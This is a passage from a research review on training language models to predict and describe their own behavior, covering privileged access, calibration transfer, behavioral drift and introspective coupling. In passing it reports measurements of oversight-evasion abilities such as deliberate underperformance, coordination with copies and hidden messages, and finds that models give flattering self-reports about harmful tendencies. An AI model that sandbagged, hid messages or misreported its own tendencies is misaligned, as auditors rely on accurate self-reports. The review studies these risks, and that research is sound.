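| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.040 | −0.095 | +0.135 |

The Llama and Qwen figures are weak evidence, because elsewhere in the paper Blandfort and Pawar exclude both models' results on this test as too noisy to score. Gemma's figures are more convincing, and more typical behavior can explain less than a third of its gain.

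The subtraction is also a rough correction, because correlations aren't additive. DeepSeek's self-reports barely improved, but its difference is larger than Llama's because its behavior became less typical. In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to say how its rates differed from those of other models. Llama's behavior then moved so far from that of the other models that the researchers considered the result of the subtraction uninterpretable.

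The check also matters for ordinary self-prediction training. When they trained Llama to predict properties of single replies, as Binder and colleagues had done, its self-reports on DiscrimEval improved. Predictions from other models improved by about as much, so the gain was not evidence of better self-knowledge.

### Preventing and detecting drift

Fixed labels are the easiest way to remove the model's incentive to change its behavior to match its predictions, but its behavior can still drift during training. How quickly the labels become outdated depends on the training. Refreshing them made no significant difference for Zeng and colleagues, whose adapters changed behavior only slightly. Adapters can cause larger changes, though, as with Llama-3.3-70B's 27-point shift.

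A penalty can limit the drift itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. Their loss has two parts:

loss = explanation loss + λ × KL(original model's answers ‖ current model's answers)

The KL term is zero if the current model gives every answer the same probability as the original, and it grows as the two diverge. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the model's behavior drifted further, and its explanations fit the old behavior better than the new. With λ at about 0.005 or more, behavior stayed much closer to the original, and the explanations fit the new behavior better.

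The penalty reduced drift but didn't eliminate it. In one set of runs with fixed labels, the trained model gave the same answers as the original, both with and without the hint, on about 80% of the questions. Such a penalty also directly constrains behavior only on the kinds of prompts researchers include, so behavior on other prompts may still change.

Refreshing the labels more often doesn't necessarily stop behavior from changing. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues generated new labels from the current model at every training step, and only about 50% of the answers still matched the original, despite the penalty. The comparison with the 80% isn't controlled, because they deliberately made some of the new labels wrong. But the match stayed near 50% whatever share of the labels was wrong, so the wrong labels don't obviously explain the drift. Guo and colleagues retrained all of the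 model's weights, which may be why they saw large changes where Zeng and colleagues apparently didn't.

Researchers can apply this theory by training in repeated rounds, each time measuring the model's behavior and using the measurements as labels. The labels stay fixed within a round, so the model can't improve its score by changing its behavior. Each new round can update the model's reports to reflect changes in behavior from the round before. Blandfort and Pawar present their experiment as one such round, and the next would train the original model on the changed model's behavior. They ran only one, so their results don't show whether Llama's reports and behavior would stabilize together. If they did, the reports would accurately describe a model that might behave quite differently from the original.

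A developer can also keep using the original model and use the trained version only to answer questions about it, as in the tests with secret aims. Fixed labels then stay correct, but one version of the model is describing another.

If training changes the model in use, the developer has to measure its behavior again afterwards. Comparing the model's reports with the new measurements shows whether they are accurate now, but a model that had changed its behavior to match its predictions would also pass this test. To detect such a change, the developer also needs measurements from before training. These could show, for example, that a model that now always says "yes" used to say it only 60% of the time.

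## Does a trained model know itself, or AI models in general?

A model can predict its own behavior accurately without any special knowledge of itself. Suppose it predicts that it would abandon a correct answer if a user objected, and then does so. The prediction may have come from the wording of the prompt, from general knowledge that AI assistants often give in to users, or from similar questions in its self-assessment training. An outsider with the same information could have made the same prediction. A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that such an outsider lacks.

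Binder and colleagues propose that a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably fails this test, because the model's fine-tuning data or prompt is likely to contain it. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" might pass, but it fails if the training data include many corrections of the model's multiplication, since another model could draw the same conclusion from them.

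This standard is demanding. When Plunkett and colleagues taught models random preferences, the models couldn't have learned the weights behind those preferences from general knowledge, but an outsider might have worked them out from the 5,000 training choices. To show privileged access, researchers have to let an outsider try to work out the answer from the same data.

### Training an outsider on the same facts

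Binder and colleagues did this with a method called cross-prediction. They trained Llama 70B to predict properties of its own replies, such as the second character. They then trained GPT-4o to predict the trained Llama's recorded behavior, using the same number and mix of examples. This setup slightly favored GPT-4o, because both models were tested on predicting the trained Llama, but Llama's own training labels described its behavior before training.

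Llama still predicted itself better, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Llama wasn't just better at this kind of task, because when the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior better than Llama could. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since in a separate test GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama hardly rose after 10,000 examples, leveling off at 35.2%. If training had made Llama's behavior more predictable, that would have helped GPT-4o too, so it wouldn't explain the gap.

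Li and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to predict the effects of removing a hint or replacing activations. The table combines their results with those of Binder and colleagues, which are in the rows for Llama 70B and GPT-4o.

| What the models had to predict | Model being predicted | Accuracy of that model | Accuracy of the other model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
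| Properties of short replies | Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Properties of short replies | GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Effect of removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |
| Effect of replacing activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Effect of replacing activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" sways the answer | Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% |

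The last row is the exception. Llama 70B learned to predict when it would be swayed, but GPT-4o learned to predict it slightly better.

Li and colleagues' work on features suggests that the advantage isn't exclusive to the model itself. Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features scored 76.2 out of 100 with a judge. Its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on the same features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. In a repeat with Gemma-2-9B, the version fine-tuned to follow instructions described the base model's features better than the base model did (57.1 against 43.5).

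Li and colleagues connect this to how similar the two models' activations are. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to read the smaller model's activations, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. A model reading another model's activations is therefore at a disadvantage on this task partly because their format is unfamiliar.

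### Where outsiders do as well

Zeng and colleagues trained models to estimate how likely an edit to the prompt was to change an output. Some learned from their own behavior and others from another model's. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behavior better than Llama did. This is weak evidence against privileged access, because Qwen was much better at these tasks before training. Llama might have had useful information about itself but been less able to use it.

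In another pair, each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Qwen3-8B had a skill score of 0.129 on its own behavior, compared with 0.067 for GPT-OSS-20B. On GPT-OSS-20B's behavior, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.125 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.085. However, the two self-prediction scores equal the models' averages over all nine question formats, including one that asks for the model's full output. A model can do well on that format simply by answering the original prompt, a shortcut that Binder and colleagues designed their questions to avoid. Some of the advantage in self-prediction may come from this shortcut.

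*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the earlier results. It used the same two models as Li and colleagues but covered a much wider range of behavior. An AI investigator looked for odd replies to prompts taken mostly from real user conversations, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30.

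Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples about themselves, and separate copies on the same number of examples about the other model. On well over a thousand held-out questions about each model, the other model, trained on examples about it, did as well as the model itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well as the trained models or slightly better, though it had no training on either model's behavior and saw only the conversation and the question.

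Kapoor and colleagues found that capable models can also readily learn to estimate how likely another model's answers are to be correct, without any knowledge of its internals. Mistral 7B often did this better for LLaMA-2's answers than LLaMA-2 did. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found some signs that models judge their own knowledge best. Kapoor and colleagues' result isn't surprising, since correctness depends on the world as well as on the model. For example, a model trained on the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital can use it to mark "Sydney" wrong, whichever model gave that answer.

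*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, cites another negative result. Song and colleagues found that models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than other models' temperatures. But software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network would have to infer the setting from the text. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has access to what its network computes.

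### Asking about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar tested general knowledge more directly. Their main experiments used models without self-assessment training. They measured how often each model did things such as abandoning a correct answer or breaking a policy, and how this varied across situations. They then asked the model to predict those rates, either for itself or for "capable AI agents in general".

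The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured rates, averaged over nine evaluations. A correlation of 0 means the predictions did not help identify which situations had higher rates.

| Information provided | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Prediction from other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (their reports about themselves) |
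| The model's measured rates in other situations | +0.19 | – | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record) |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (their predictions about themselves) |

More information improved predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. Even a model's own record helped an outside analyst more than it helped the model. The average of the other models' measured behavior predicted the target model's behavior at +0.53, without any questions to the target model.

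The comparison between +0.24 and +0.35 is a little unfair, because the second figure averages several models' answers, which cancels out some of their errors. A cleaner test is to compare a single model's answers with its own behavior and with the other models' behavior. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behavior and +0.25 with the others', a difference of only 0.02.

On some tests, models behaved so similarly that there was little for one to know about itself in particular. Models mostly do badly on the same exam subjects, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in their accuracy was specific to one model. On the tests of policy violations by agents, about 97% was specific, and asking a model about itself worked slightly better than asking it about agents in general (+0.11 against −0.09 on one test, and +0.22 against +0.02 on the other). But other models' predictions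 about themselves fit the target model about as well as its own did (+0.24 and +0.21). These tests also measure self-knowledge poorly, because the model had to predict a long interaction from only the start of each task.

The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for agents in general, enough to turn a predicted 40% into 25%. With the exact test questions, the difference was 0.09. On tests of ability, where a high rate is good, models rated themselves higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than the comparisons they planned in advance.

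### Do these results conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models had to predict. Binder and colleagues asked about one short reply, which a model can partly compute while answering the question. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations, which no single pass through the network computes. A model could therefore have privileged access to its next word but not to its general tendencies. The results for untrained models don't conflict, since those in Binder and colleagues' experiments also predicted themselves poorly.

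The contrast between Li and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues is harder to explain, because the models were the same and both groups asked about changes to the prompt. One difference is that Li and colleagues gave the predictor the question and the hint but not the answer, so a model that could work out its own answer had an advantage. Karvonen and colleagues showed the whole conversation, including the reply, so the outsider also had the answer. The replies in their study were also much longer than a single letter, so the effect of an edit would be harder to compute in one pass.

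Karvonen and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Privileged access may be fragile, appearing with some pairs of models and not others. It may also take more data to emerge on varied questions, because a model has to learn how it generally behaves before it can learn to use any privileged access it has. Training both predictors on increasing amounts of data would test the second explanation. If it is right, the model should eventually predict its own behavior better than the other model does.

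Privileged access is harder to show when the outside model is stronger, but strength doesn't explain everything. GPT-4o was stronger than Llama 70B and still predicted Llama's behavior less accurately than Llama did. Blandfort and Pawar argue that other models' measured behavior is a tougher comparison than the predictions of one outside model trained on a limited set of examples. That comparison would probably be less tough on Binder and colleagues' questions, which they chose partly because models answer them differently.

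Even when a model predicts its own behavior better than the outsider does, the result doesn't show how it does so. A model that merely answers a rephrased question would have the same advantage. This advantage counts as privileged access in Binder and colleagues' sense, but it doesn't require the model to examine its own thinking.

### When the difference matters

Someone deciding whether to trust an answer or hand a task to another model needs only an accurate estimate, so they should use an outsider's estimates if those are better. Privileged access can still save money when labels are expensive. In Li and colleagues' feature experiment, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score with less than 1% of the training features, while Qwen3-8B reached only 35% of its own, lower final score.

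The difference matters most when a model is unusual. Suppose most assistants abandon a correct answer 10% of the time and one does so 60% of the time. A self-report based on general knowledge of AI models would give 10% for all of them, including the one an auditor most needs to find. A good average score across ordinary models wouldn't reveal this error. The test of introspection adapters is better, because general knowledge of AI models isn't enough to tell apart two altered copies of the same model.

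For models without such training, Blandfort and Pawar advise against being reassured when a model says "I would not". If nobody can measure the behavior directly, they recommend measuring a similar model or asking the model what a capable AI agent would do, which avoids much of the flattery in its answers about itself. But neither method can reveal a fault that only this model has.

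## How far do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Self-reports are most useful to an auditor in situations that nobody has measured, but training can't cover those situations. Training usually helps with new passages from the same dataset and with new datasets. For example, a model that has learned to predict the second letter of its Wikipedia completions might also do so for new Wikipedia passages or for lists of animals. Training helps unevenly with new questions, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's reply. Training on single answers has mostly failed to teach models to describe how they tend to behave across many situations.

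### New prompts and new datasets

Most successes in self-prediction involve new prompts or new datasets. GPT-3.5 predicted 37.5% of its own answers correctly on new prompts from the six datasets it was trained on, and 37.3% on the six held-out datasets. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the match could be partly luck. Some held-out datasets were quite different in content from the training datasets. For example, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking option, then tested them on predicting their choices between short-term and long-term benefits.

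The gains did not extend much beyond questions of this kind. Binder and colleagues tested the trained GPT-4o on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. To control for the effect of extra practice, they trained a second GPT-4o on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, so that it could learn the tasks without predicting itself. Overall, the self-prediction model scored 0.48, the comparison model 0.49 and untrained GPT-4o 0.47. The self-prediction model did better on only one part, Predict Tokens, which closely resembles its training. It scored 0.41 there, while the other two scored 0.26.

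Binder and colleagues also tested abilities that could help a model evade oversight, and the gains reassuringly carried over little to these. The trained GPT-4o's score for coordinating with copies of itself rose from −0.05 to 0, which is still low. It was worse than the comparison model at deliberately underperforming. It was one percentage point more accurate than the comparison model at passing hidden messages, but they consider this difference too small to matter, since two training runs can differ for other reasons.

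### New question formats

Zeng and colleagues tested transfer between question formats most thoroughly. They used reinforcement learning to train each of three models on one of their nine formats at a time, then tested it on all nine. That gives 72 combinations per model in which the test format differs from the training format. The table shows how often the skill score rose above the untrained model's.

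| Model | Improved on the trained format | Improved on another format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 of 9 | 58 of 72 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 of 9 | 50 of 72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 of 9 | 38 of 72 |

Qwen's 38 is close to the 36 we would expect if training on one format had no consistent effect on the others. Llama's result is much better, and in one case it improved more after training on a different format than after training on the tested one. Its skill at picking which of three edits would change its answer rose from −0.058 to +0.068 after training on that question, but to +0.148 after training to identify which part of the prompt mattered most. But GPT-OSS got worse at the yes-or-no question about edits after training on any of the formats, including that one.

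Training on almost any format taught GPT-OSS to keep its reasoning short enough to finish with a readable answer, so some of the gains on new tasks are unrelated to self-knowledge.

A harder test used long conversations in which one AI played the user and the tools. A judge scored the target model from 1 to 10 on behaviors such as self-preservation. Another AI then edited the conversation, and the researchers replayed it from the edit. The target model had to predict its new score without seeing either full version. Training on these predictions alone raised GPT-OSS-20B's and Llama-3.1-8B's average skill on the nine single-turn formats but lowered Qwen3-8B's. Zeng and colleagues judge this transfer weaker and less reliable than the gains from training on the nine formats directly.

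The training method also matters. In one comparison, models trained only on the question of how likely an edit was to change the output. The supervised examples contained the model's own answers to the original and edited prompts, followed by the correct probability. The table shows average skill across all nine formats.

| Training on one format | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.007 | +0.108 |
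| Supervised | −0.069 | −0.019 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | −0.110 | +0.104 |
| Reinforcement learning only | +0.070 | +0.129 |

Both models scored lower after supervised training than with no training. Later reinforcement learning reversed nearly all of the drop for Qwen, but not for Llama. Zeng and colleagues read the answers to questions in unfamiliar formats and found gibberish, which scores zero. They think supervised training pulls the model toward the format of its example answers, so that it can no longer produce the formats other questions need. The models may therefore have scored low as much because they couldn't express their self-knowledge as because they lacked it.

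Supervised training might still transfer to new tasks. Binder and colleagues used it successfully, though they tested only familiar questions. Zeng and colleagues trained on only one format at a time, and a mixture of formats might have prevented the collapse.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the models that Li and colleagues had trained to say how removing a hint would change their answers. The Llama and Qwen versions had skill scores of −0.385 and −0.377. Zeng and colleagues present these as scores for predicting the full output, but by their definition that format can't score below zero. The reinforcement learning scores they report alongside these match averages over all nine formats, so these two are probably averages too. Either way, models that were good at explaining the effect of a hint did badly on other questions about themselves.

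### From single answers to general tendencies

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model that learns to predict its next answer also learns how it generally behaves. They repeated their tests of general tendencies on the four models they had trained to predict single answers, giving each model either a description of the situation or the exact test questions. The table shows the gains on single answers and the change in the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

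| Model | Accuracy on single answers | Tendencies, from a description | Tendencies, from the exact questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 | +0.45 → +0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 | +0.23 → +0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 | +0.20 → +0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 | +0.40 → +0.33 |

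Llama got much better at predicting single answers but barely improved at describing its tendencies. The other models show much the same pattern, so a high self-prediction score is no evidence that a model can describe its own tendencies.

Training on rates also produced narrow gains. Models trained to predict how often they would answer "yes" improved on new categories of yes-or-no questions. But when they predicted other behaviors from a description, none of the four models' average correlations rose by more than 0.04. When they were shown the exact questions, the correlation fell for three models (Llama's from 0.47 to 0.34) and rose for Gemma, from 0.20 to 0.48. More than half of Gemma's gain came from one test of harmful behavior, and Blandfort and Pawar consider the rest noise.

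They conclude that training at one level of abstraction improves only that level. The evidence is better for the models trained on single answers, which they tested on tendencies. They never asked the models trained on rates to predict single answers. Their claim that rate training doesn't help with single answers relies on the version with the exact questions, where the models still predict a rate.

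### Why tendencies might be harder to learn

Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that training a model to predict a rate can only teach it to associate a kind of question with a number, much as it might memorize a fact. Their reason is that a model computes its answer to a prompt in a single pass but never computes a rate across many situations that way. If they are right, gains should appear mostly on the kinds of question in the training data, which is roughly what they found.

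The hypothesis may also explain why neither kind of training helped much when the models could see the exact test questions. A model can already run each question through its network, but it lacks a way to average the results, including their variation between attempts.

But it can't be true of every tendency. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report how much weight they gave different factors in some of their choices, and the models' reports on new kinds of choice also improved. Introspection adapters can describe planted behaviors in models that other researchers built. Some tendencies may come from a constant influence on the network, which would reconcile these results. Bozoukov and colleagues made a model both take risks and report doing so by adding a single vector to its activations. A model might learn to detect such an influence because it is present in every computation,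 but a rate that depends on hundreds of separate reactions has no such source.

Blandfort and Pawar propose several ways to test their account:

- Show a model all the questions at once and ask for its overall rate, then ask about each question separately and average the answers. If averaging is the obstacle, the separate questions should give the better estimate, although the information is the same.
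- Have the model write out its answer to a question before making its prediction. An improvement would suggest that it can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted.
- Test models trained on single answers and models trained on rates at both tasks. The account predicts almost no transfer in either direction.
- Train a probe to predict a model's rates from its activations while it answers. Success would mean that the information is there but the model doesn't report it.

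If averaging turns out to be the obstacle, an auditor could collect many single predictions from the model and average them. This would be most useful on long tasks that are expensive to run, but models have struggled to predict the outcomes of those tasks.

### Confidence on unfamiliar subjects

Testing a model on new subjects helps show what confidence training has taught it. Training on history questions might improve its confidence estimates in law if it has learned to recognize its own uncertainty, but not if it has only learned which history topics it finds hard. Binder and colleagues make a similar argument, and cite Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 work among several studies with some evidence of transfer, though the training and test tasks in those studies vary widely.

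Calibration and discrimination (measured by AUROC) can also carry over to different degrees. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) measured both in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They sampled several answers from GPT-4.1-mini to each training question and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. The confidence label was the usual accuracy at that level of agreement. They trained the model on three datasets together and tested it on those and three others.

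| Test questions | In training? | AUROC | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | Yes | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school math) | Yes | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Yes | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | No | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | No | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |

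AUROC rose by about 0.17 on familiar datasets and 0.05 on new ones. Discrimination improved a little on every new dataset, but calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. The model was already fairly well calibrated there, so learning to state lower confidence in general may have made it underconfident.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models on math problems and tested them on three sets of non-math questions. It re-ran Damani and colleagues' reward, which combines correctness with the Brier score, and compared it with a new method in which the model states its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The target for the first statement is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the target for the second is whether that particular answer is right. The table gives calibration error, then AUROC, for the 7-billion-parameter model.

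| Test questions | Before confidence training | Correctness + Brier | Two confidence statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math (trained subject) | 0.208 / 0.644 | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.028 / 0.806 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 / 0.763 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.082 / 0.809 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 0.419 / 0.584 | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.093 / 0.585 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.720 / 0.592 | 0.546 / 0.655 | 0.296 / 0.669 |

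On GPQA, the new method removed most of the calibration error but did not change AUROC. The model had learned to be less confident about hard science questions, but not to tell which of its answers were more likely to be wrong. A 30-billion-parameter model did better, with AUROC rising from 0.626 to 0.731. On SimpleQA, the smaller model got only 5% of the questions right. Its calibration error of 0.296 would correspond to an average stated confidence of about 35%, which is still badly overconfident.

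Two training methods can produce similar calibration on the training subject but very different calibration on other subjects. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets of the two statements, the smaller model's calibration error barely changed on math (from 0.028 to 0.024) but rose from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. They also used results on the math test to choose which version of each model to report, so the math scores make the models look slightly better than they are.

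A change in difficulty may be one reason calibration suffers. If a model learns on math to report 80% confidence at a certain level of uncertainty, it will be overconfident on obscure facts where the same level goes with 30% accuracy. *Shared Doubt* (2026) supports this with research on languages. It used a probe on the model's activations, not a trained self-report, to carry confidence estimates from one language to another. Calibration carried over best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate. The most distant language was consistently the hardest to transfer to.

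Even without confidence training, models are often less well calibrated outside English. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Final Layer* that LLaMA3's average calibration error was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. Training a model to give probabilities doesn't necessarily solve this. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) found that confidence thresholds failed to carry over between languages in models fine-tuned to assign a probability to each possible answer. A hospital that accepts answers above 90% in English would need to recheck that threshold before using it in Swahili.

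### Rating one answer and comparing two

Training a model to express confidence in one way can also fail to improve how it expresses confidence in another. Steyvers and colleagues had models either rate their confidence in one answer or say which of two questions they were more likely to get right. If a model learned to use a single internal sense of uncertainty, it should improve at both tasks. But training GPT-4.1-mini on ratings did not improve its comparisons, and training it on comparisons did not improve its ratings. The lack of percentages in the comparison training can't explain the second result, because AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. They conclude that the model learned two separate routines.

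Training on ratings and comparisons together mostly worked better than training on one alone. On the three unfamiliar datasets, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.79, about 0.03 higher on average than after training on ratings alone, and its comparisons improved too. Llama-3.1-70B's ratings improved by a similar amount, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone, so the benefit of mixed training doesn't carry over reliably from one model to another.

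## Do the gains survive further training?

Developers often keep training a model after it has learned to describe itself. They may teach it new facts, make its tone warmer or train it on harder math problems. The model might then lose the skill, or it might keep the skill but still describe how it used to behave. Researchers can detect a lost skill by comparing the accuracy of the model's reports before and after the later training. To detect outdated reports, they have to find prompts where the model's behavior has changed and check whether the reports match the old behavior or the new.

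### Predictions after a change in behavior

Binder and colleagues ran the most direct test. After training GPT-4o to predict properties of its replies, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked the model about itself. The fine-tuning changed its answers to other prompts, so its predictions should change too. For example, if it used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China", it should predict "h" as the second character instead of "o".

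On held-out prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, 35.4% of its predictions matched its new behavior and 21.7% matched its old behavior. Its predictions still matched the new behavior more often after the researchers corrected for its answers becoming less varied. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

We would expect this if the model works out its reply and then reports a property of it, because the report would change when the reply does. This holds whether the process counts as introspection or only as answering a rephrased question. A model that had memorized facts about itself would have kept predicting "o".

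The experiment is weaker evidence of how much skill the model lost. The model scored 35.4%, well below the 49.4% it scored on the held-out datasets before the extra fine-tuning, but the prompts differ, and those where its answer changed may be harder. Binder and colleagues mention that models lost their ability to predict themselves when the later fine-tuning used more than 1,000 examples, a small number compared with the 30,000 that taught the skill. Early tests suggested that mixing some self-prediction examples into the later training reduced this loss. The paper gives no figures for either observation.

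Reports can also lag behind behavior. In one experiment, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on randomly generated preferences without training it to report them. An early version already made most choices as intended, but an auditor who asked about its preferences would have got a poor description of them. By checkpoint 3,000, the model's score for its choices had risen modestly to 0.92, while the score for its reports had jumped to 0.83.

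Vaugrante and colleagues' retrained models showed the opposite error. Their self-ratings of harmfulness fell more than their measured harmfulness did. The gap appeared in the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, but in the full-size trivia model, measured harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. Nobody had trained these models to rate themselves, so the result doesn't show whether such training would have prevented the error.

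### Introspective coupling

Guo and colleagues found that a model's explanations can follow its current behavior even when all the training labels describe its old behavior, an effect they call introspective coupling. They observed it when they trained Qwen3-8B to explain the effect of removing part of a prompt while penalizing drift from its original answers. In the main runs, the penalty had the same weight as the explanation loss.

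The model's behavior still drifted somewhat despite the penalty, so some examples could show whether its explanations matched its old behavior or its new behavior. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, so the correct explanation was that removing the hint would change its answer to B. If the trained model answers B both times, the correct explanation is now that its answer would stay the same. The table shows how often the trained model's explanation matched its current behavior on held-out examples where the old and current behavior differed.

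| Task | What the researchers removed | Sided with current behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | A hint such as "Hint: A" | 79% |
| Judging who was at fault in a personal story | An instruction presenting the story as a Reddit post | 82% |
| Answering or refusing a request | A description of the user, such as a sex-education teacher | 63% |

A model with no preference for either description would score at most 50%, so the effect is much weaker for refusals. The refusal task is also harder because the model has to predict a property of a full written response rather than a single answer.

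On the exam questions, 88% of the explanations matched the trained model's own behavior and 78.5% matched the original model's. To check whether the new behavior was easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the trained model's behavior and explanations. This copy explained the trained model correctly only 78.5% of the time, so the trained model had an advantage that the data alone didn't provide. The effect also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and two other sizes of Qwen3.

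One explanation is that the model learned to produce its explanations from the same internal computation that produces its answers. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They chose pairs of exam questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change one answer but not the other. They then copied activations from one question's run into the other's, at one layer and token position at a time, and measured two effects:

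shift = (score after copying − usual score) / (score in the source run − usual score)

A shift of 0 means copying had no effect, and a shift of 1 means it fully reproduced the source run's result. There is one shift for the answer and another for the explanation. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89 across positions, so the activations that affected the answer mostly affected the explanation too. The correlation was 0.527 in a model trained without the penalty and about 0.20 in the original model.

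These figures concern the model's answer with the hint present. An explanation also depends on what the model would answer without the hint, and the evidence for that is weaker. Guo and colleagues copied activations between questions where removing the hint would change the answer and questions where it wouldn't. Copying from the first kind to the second gave a positive correlation, but copying in the other direction gave none, and they don't explain the difference.

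### When explanations follow behavior

Coupling disappears without the penalty. Guo and colleagues suspected that coupling requires the labels to stay close to the model's current behavior throughout training. They tested this in the runs with new, partly wrong labels at every step. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched current behavior. At 60% or below, the explanations became inaccurate about both the old behavior and the new.

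That threshold may not apply elsewhere, because the test used a learning rate five times higher than usual. The learning rate controls the size of each training step, and the researchers raised it because wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate. In another experiment at the usual rate, they replaced Qwen's labels with labels describing Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. The penalty still kept Qwen's answers close to its original ones. Qwen's explanations matched its own behavior better than they matched Llama's, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. A developer could therefore reuse another model's labels, but the explanations would be less accurate.

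Two further results don't fit the explanation based on agreement. Raising the learning rate made behavior drift further from the labels but strengthened the coupling. Small LoRA adapters showed no coupling, even though the model's behavior drifted. Coupling appeared only at rank 96 or higher, while Binder and colleagues' adapter for Llama 70B had rank 32. Guo and colleagues conclude that agreement matters but isn't the only cause.

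Fixed labels can also produce reports that are badly out of date. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger model. The labels came from five attempts by the original model. After supervised training on the bare labels, the models kept an average of only 33.7% of their original problem-solving performance in math and 19.9% in science. One model, examined more closely, made decisions that increasingly fit the original labels as its ability declined, so it was learning to describe the original model's ability instead of its own reduced ability.

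Reinforcement learning on the same labels kept the decisions in line with current ability, but it also left that ability almost unchanged. After training, 4.5% of the labels differed, less than the 5.4% expected from random variation between attempts. This method therefore avoids the problem, but the result doesn't show that a model's self-assessment would follow a large change in its ability.

### Learning new behavior at the same time

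The drift in Guo and colleagues' main experiments was a side effect of explanation training. They also tested whether the model's explanations would extend to behavior it learned from other material. They invented science questions with meaningless terms, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal", and trained Qwen to give particular answers. At the same time, they trained it to explain the effect of hints on real exam questions, but never showed it an explanation for an invented question.

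The model nevertheless explained its answers to the invented questions correctly 90.5% of the time. On new invented questions, for which it had learned neither answers nor explanations, it scored 79.8%. It always followed the hint on these, so it had to work out which of four options it would have picked without one, and guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. A model trained on explanations but not on invented questions predicted the other model's behavior no better than chance.

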